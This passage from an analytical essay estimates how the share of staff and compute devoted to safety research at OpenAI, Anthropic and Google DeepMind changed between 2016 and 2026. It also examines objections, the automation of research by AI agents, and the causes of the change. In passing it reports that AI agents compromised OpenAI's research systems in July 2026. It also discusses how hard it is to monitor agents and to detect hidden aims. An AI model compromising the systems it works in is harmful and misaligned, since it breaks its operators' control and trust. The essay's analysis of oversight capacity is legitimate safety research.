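| OpenAI | Start of 2024 | About 30 | About 770 | 3.9% | Roughly |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 | 770–1,900 | 0.8–2.1% | Yes |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | 15–30 | About 3,000 | 0.5–1.0% | Roughly |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | About 200 | 4,500–5,300 | 3.8–4.4% | No, broad |
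| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | – | 85 | – | – |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40–80 | About 1,900 | 2.1–4.2% | – |
| Anthropic | Mid-2026 | 200–900 | About 4,000 | 5–22.5% | No, broad |
| Google DeepMind | Second half of 2022 | 20–25 | 1,000–1,500 (assumed) | 1.3–2.5% | – |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30–50 | 2,000–3,000 (assumed) | 1.0–2.5% | Nearly, adds dangerous-capability testing |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | – | – | – | – |

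The table omits two counts of seven people at OpenAI, from 2020 and 2023, because each covered a single team. It also omits an outside estimate of 30 people at Google DeepMind in 2025 because it has no matching total.

The fall in OpenAI's safety share between 2022 and 2025 is larger than the likely errors in the estimates. The lowest estimate for 2022 is more than three times the highest for 2025. To keep its share at 3.4%, OpenAI would have needed about 103 narrow safety staff in September 2025, about seven times the outside estimate of 15. Outside estimates miss people, but the count of names at DeepMind in 2022 undercounted by less than a factor of three.

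The apparent recovery at OpenAI in 2026 is much less certain. If both counts defined safety staff the same way, the number would have risen from at most 30 to 200 in eight months. Most of the difference probably comes from the broad definition used for the second count.

### The break-even test

A missing safety count for 2016 does not rule out a comparison over the whole decade. Dividing the current safety staff by the growth of the base gives the largest starting team for which the share did not fall:

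largest starting team = current safety staff ÷ growth of the base

OpenAI's total staff grew about 87-fold, from 52 in 2016 to 4,500 in 2026, so its 200 safety staff in 2026 are equivalent to 2.3 people in 2016. Safety's share of staff was 4.4% in 2026, up from 3.8% if two people worked on safety in 2016, or down from 5.8% if three did. A fall is more likely, because Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both at OpenAI by March 2017 and Amodei led a team. But the direction depends on counting one person more or less in 2016, so this is weak evidence of a change over ten years.

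The test can also use narrow safety staff or research staff. OpenAI has published neither figure for 2026, so the second and third rows below assume that 80 of the 200 did narrow safety work. The third row also assumes that research staff grew from 40 to 1,000.

| Safety staff and base | Growth of the base | Safety staff in 2026 | Largest 2016 team without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad safety staff, total staff | 87-fold | 200 | 2.3 |
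| Narrow safety staff, total staff | 87-fold | 80 (assumed) | 0.9 |
| Narrow safety staff, research staff | 25-fold (assumed) | 80 (assumed) | 3.2 |

On these assumptions, the narrow share of total staff fell if even one person worked on safety in 2016. The narrow share of research staff fell only if at least four people did, so using research staff as the base is more favourable to OpenAI.

Starting in August 2022 gives a firmer result because that year has a real count. OpenAI's staff grew 15.5-fold from then until March 2026, so 200 people in 2026 are the same share of staff as about 13 in 2022. Jacob Hilton's estimate of 30 alignment researchers in 2022 is well above 13, and his critic's guess of ten is below it. The share could therefore have risen only if the critic was right and at least 155 of the 200 do narrow safety work.

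The safety share also depends on the date of the total headcount. The same 200 people are 4.4% of 4,500 employees but 2.5% of the 8,000 that OpenAI planned to have by the end of 2026. According to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), the plan's new jobs would be mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales. The research jobs could include safety roles, such as alignment researchers.

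Anthropic says it has "hundreds" of safety staff. If that means between 5% and 22.5% of its about 4,000 people, the same shares of its 85 staff at the start of 2023 would be 4.3 to 19.1 people. Anthropic's broad share has therefore risen since then if four or fewer of the 85 worked on safety, and fallen if 20 or more did. For any number in between, it could have risen or fallen. Anthropic could easily have had 20 safety staff in early 2023, since its founders left OpenAI over safety, but only two of the 13 people known to have moved from OpenAI had held narrow safety jobs there.

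Google DeepMind offers the best case for a rising share. Its severe-risk team grew by about 90% between the start of 2023 and August 2024, so the team's share of staff rose unless total staff grew at least as much. The earlier staff total has to include Google Brain, which later merged with DeepMind. Using invented figures, if the two had 2,000 people before the merger and the combined lab had 2,500 in August 2024, the share would have risen by about half. The table doesn't show this rise because its 2022 base excludes Brain.

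### When one lab outgrows another

The combined safety share of several labs can fall even when no single lab's share does. Suppose lab A keeps 10 safety staff among 100 employees, while lab B keeps 2% of its staff on safety and grows from 100 people to 900. The combined share falls from 6% (12 of 200) to 2.8% (28 of 1,000).

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
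| Lab B | 2 of 100 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Both together | 12 of 200 (6%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

The combined share more than halves because lab B grows from half of the total to nine tenths. Neither lab has changed its priorities. An analyst can remove this effect by keeping each lab's weight the same at both dates. If each lab counts for half, the combined share is 6% both times.

The real counts could mislead in the same way. In 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind together had 50 to 55 alignment researchers, according to their employees' estimates. Using the assumed totals for DeepMind, these researchers made up between 2.8% and 4.3% of the two labs' combined staff, and 3.4% at the midpoint. Olson's count for four labs in March 2026 also comes to 3.4%, which could suggest that nothing changed.

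The match is a coincidence. The 2026 count adds Anthropic and xAI, and it may include staff counted under a broad definition of safety. OpenAI also grew from about a fifth of the combined workforce to about two fifths, so its safety share now has about twice the weight in the total. A new company with a higher safety share could offset a large fall at OpenAI and leave the combined share flat.

### The case that safety lost ground

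The argument that safety lost ground has four premises:

1. The labs' total staff grew many times over.
2. Safety staff grew by a smaller factor.
3. The safety counts at both dates cover the same kind of work.
4. A smaller share leaves a lab less able to manage the dangers of its models.

Total staff clearly grew. There is good evidence that safety staff grew more slowly than total staff at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, but whether the same happened at Anthropic is unknown, and at Google DeepMind it is doubtful. The definitions are consistent enough to compare those years at OpenAI, but not the whole decade.

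The first three premises are about counting. The last, that a lower share means less protection, needs a separate argument, because someone could accept that OpenAI's safety share fell by two thirds or more and still deny that the company became less safe. Some of the objections below challenge the arithmetic, and others challenge this last premise.

### Do sales staff inflate the base?

Hiring salespeople lowers safety's share without taking anyone off safety work. This objection could explain much of the change at OpenAI since 2022. Hilton put researchers at about half of the company that year, roughly 145 people, of whom 30 (21%) worked on alignment. If OpenAI had 1,000 research staff among its 4,500 employees in March 2026, research's share of the company had fallen to 22%. An alignment group that stayed at 21% of research staff would have grown to 207 people but made up 4.6% of total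 staff, compared with 10% in 2022.

That is close to the 200 safety staff OpenAI reported in 2026. If all 200 did narrow safety work, growth outside research would explain nearly the whole fall. If only 80 did, it would explain the fall from 10% to 4.6%, but not the further fall to 1.8%. In that case, the narrow share of research staff would have fallen from 21% to 8%.

The objection fails for 2024, when OpenAI's AGI safety group lost about 14 people, according to an estimate Goldman reported. The group's share of research staff must have fallen as well as its share of total staff, unless research staff also shrank by nearly half.

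Not all the other hiring was commercial, either. Denain and Hutcheson found that in March 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for several teams that build simulated settings where models learn new skills. OpenAI was hiring researchers to develop training methods based on simulators and self-play. Any comparison of safety with capabilities should include those jobs in its base.

### Safety work outside safety teams

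Counting safety team members misses the safety work that other employees do. To keep safety's share at its August 2022 level of 10%, OpenAI would have needed about 466 safety staff in March 2026, or 266 more than it reported. To make up that difference, the other 4,300 employees would have had to spend an average of 6% of their time on safety, about two and a half hours a week.

That is possible for engineers who train models, but hard to believe for salespeople and lawyers. The true requirement is also higher, because some OpenAI staff already did embedded safety work in 2022 and only an increase since then would count.

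OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains the best evidence that such work can be large. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Until 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra, its newest model, went to testing safety and security improvements. Safety's share of compute was briefly above 50% in that small part of the company's research, though a headcount would have shown no change.

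On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by another 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the reduction. By these figures, total use in the workloads OpenAI studied fell by only about 2%. Researchers had mostly moved their experiments to models without the new restrictions, so limiting one model did not by itself free much compute for safety.

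According to IT之家, Anthropic called its 6% figure for safety research a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for safety classifiers. Safety's share would be higher if these were included, but Anthropic did not publish that figure.

Embedded work is also unlikely to cover every kind of safety research. Delaney and colleagues examined three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. Human feedback, their largest category, makes models more useful. They found only one paper on deliberately creating misaligned models to test safety methods, two on systems that are safe by design, and none on the risks of many AI systems interacting. They did not expect companies' incentives to study these three subjects to grow much. Product engineers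 under pressure to improve a model have little reason to work on them, so specialists remain hard to replace in these areas.

### Does safety research have to grow with the company?

The amount of safety work a lab needs depends more on how many models it builds, how capable they are and how widely its staff and customers use them than on the size of the company. A lab that opens ten sales offices, for example, does not need ten times as many people to study deception in its models.

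Suppose a lab of 100 people has 10 safety staff. Five do research whose results last, and five test the two new models the lab releases each year. The lab then grows to 2,000 people and releases eight models a year. If each test takes as much work as before, the lab needs 25 safety staff, or 1.3% of the company, down from 10%. If each model also takes three times as long to test, it needs 65, or 3.3%. In both cases, the share falls steeply even though the lab gets all the safety work it needs.

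This is a strong argument against treating a falling share as proof of danger. It is weaker as a defense of OpenAI's record in 2024, when the number of AGI safety staff itself fell. The lab was training more capable models at the time, so a smaller group would have been enough only if the work had become easier.

Evidence suggests the work is getting harder. OpenAI warned that more capable systems "can become harder to monitor" and that it could not assume safety would keep pace. There is also more to monitor. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in six months. If a constant fraction of the agents' activity needed checking, OpenAI could not realistically hire fast enough to keep up.

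Anthropic already relies on software for most of this checking, and people review only about 50 transcripts a week. That could be adequate if the software picks the right 50, but adding reviewers in proportion to company staff would make little difference either way. The reliability of the automated checks matters more, and safety's share of staff doesn't measure it.

### Research done by AI systems

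If AI agents do much of a lab's research, a small safety team can accomplish more than its size suggests. The same is true of every other research team, so this objection holds only if safety researchers gained at least as much from automation as their colleagues did.

OpenAI found that agents in its research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked before June 2026, but by mid-August they were contributing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and it did not separate safety research from the rest.

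That missing split could change the answer a great deal. Suppose safety researchers are 10% of research staff. If they use agents as heavily as their colleagues and an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, they do 10% of the work. If they use only one agent-workday for each of their own while everyone else uses 3.1, their share is about 5%. At 6.2 agent-workdays, it is about 16%. (An agent's workday is probably worth less than a person's, because people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.)

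Anthropic's automation index covers all of its research. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimated Claude now led about a quarter of that work, up from below 1% in February 2026. To produce the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy rated how far AI had taken it over. No category was fully automated. Because the ratings came from Anthropic's own models, the trend is more informative than the exact percentage.

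A second Anthropic figure, about 12%, might show whether safety work benefited, but two outlets disagree on what it measures. IT之家 reported it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, twice safety's 6% share of all research compute. EconoTimes reported it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would not show whether safety work benefited.

If IT之家 is right, safety work at Anthropic was more automated than other research. Its compute would have been AI-driven at 2.1 times the rate for everything else:

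(12% ÷ 6%) ÷ (88% ÷ 94%) = 2.1

That ratio is the same however much of the company's research is AI-driven. It would be the first good evidence that safety gained more from automation than capabilities did, though it covers only one week and measures the compute used, not the results. If EconoTimes' reading is right, there is no such evidence.

Agents can do some safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project that Claude agents ran from start to finish. The agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The project had a numerical score, so the agents could try many ideas and see immediately which worked.

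Other safety questions have no such score. Checking that a model has no hidden aims is much harder than checking that a training program runs faster. OpenAI could measure its agents' success only on tasks with an outcome it could verify, and high-level planning still made up a tiny part of their output. As agents take over the tasks they do well, the remaining tasks limit progress, and safety research may have more of these. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep up as AI accelerates other research.

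Access to chips could also hold safety back. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

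METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that the true figure is below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. One version of the argument uses this formula:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Tadepalli applied it to software progress, but it can also illustrate a safety team's position. Suppose agents double the effective labour of both safety and capabilities researchers, but only the capabilities researchers get three times as much compute. Capabilities research then speeds up 2.4-fold and safety research 1.5-fold, so safety's pace relative to capabilities falls by 39% even though both groups have the same agents.

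The objection therefore makes headcounts less reliable but does not show that safety kept its share of resources. OpenAI has published nothing that separates the two kinds of work, and Anthropic's most relevant figure is disputed. If safety does benefit equally from agents, its share of compute becomes a more important measure than its share of staff.

### What caused the change

Of the causes that affect the base, commercial expansion has the best evidence. Anthropic found in its own study that hiring in sales, finance and recruiting had outpaced technical hiring, and job advertisements suggest the same at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson counted 10 openings at each company for government sales alone. But expansion explains only why a safety team had to grow to keep its share, not why it didn't grow. The expansion itself did not prevent OpenAI from hiring more safety researchers in 2024 or replacing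 those who had left.

Companies describe competition as a pressure, but its effect on safety staffing is an inference. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. That gives managers a strong reason to put people and chips into capabilities research. Competition could also encourage safety work that makes products more reliable and attracts cautious customers. No public document shows a lab cutting a safety team's budget because of something a competitor did.

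The evidence for a shortage of candidates is mostly testimony from early 2023, when Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that OpenAI would have liked to hire more alignment researchers. High salaries in later job advertisements are consistent with a shortage, although labs also pay capabilities researchers very well. A shortage could have slowed hiring, but it does not explain why OpenAI lost existing staff or why its managers refused requests for chips. A fair test would compare how long vacancies for safety and capabilities researchers stay open. Epoch AI's daily archive of advertisements may eventually make this possible.

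Management choice has the most direct evidence, nearly all of it from OpenAI. Its leaders reportedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute despite the 20% pledge. Managers have also sometimes favoured safety, as with OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026. These decisions show that leaders could change safety's resources quickly when they wanted to, but we can't tell from them how much of the decade's change came from deliberate choices and how much from hiring for everything else first.
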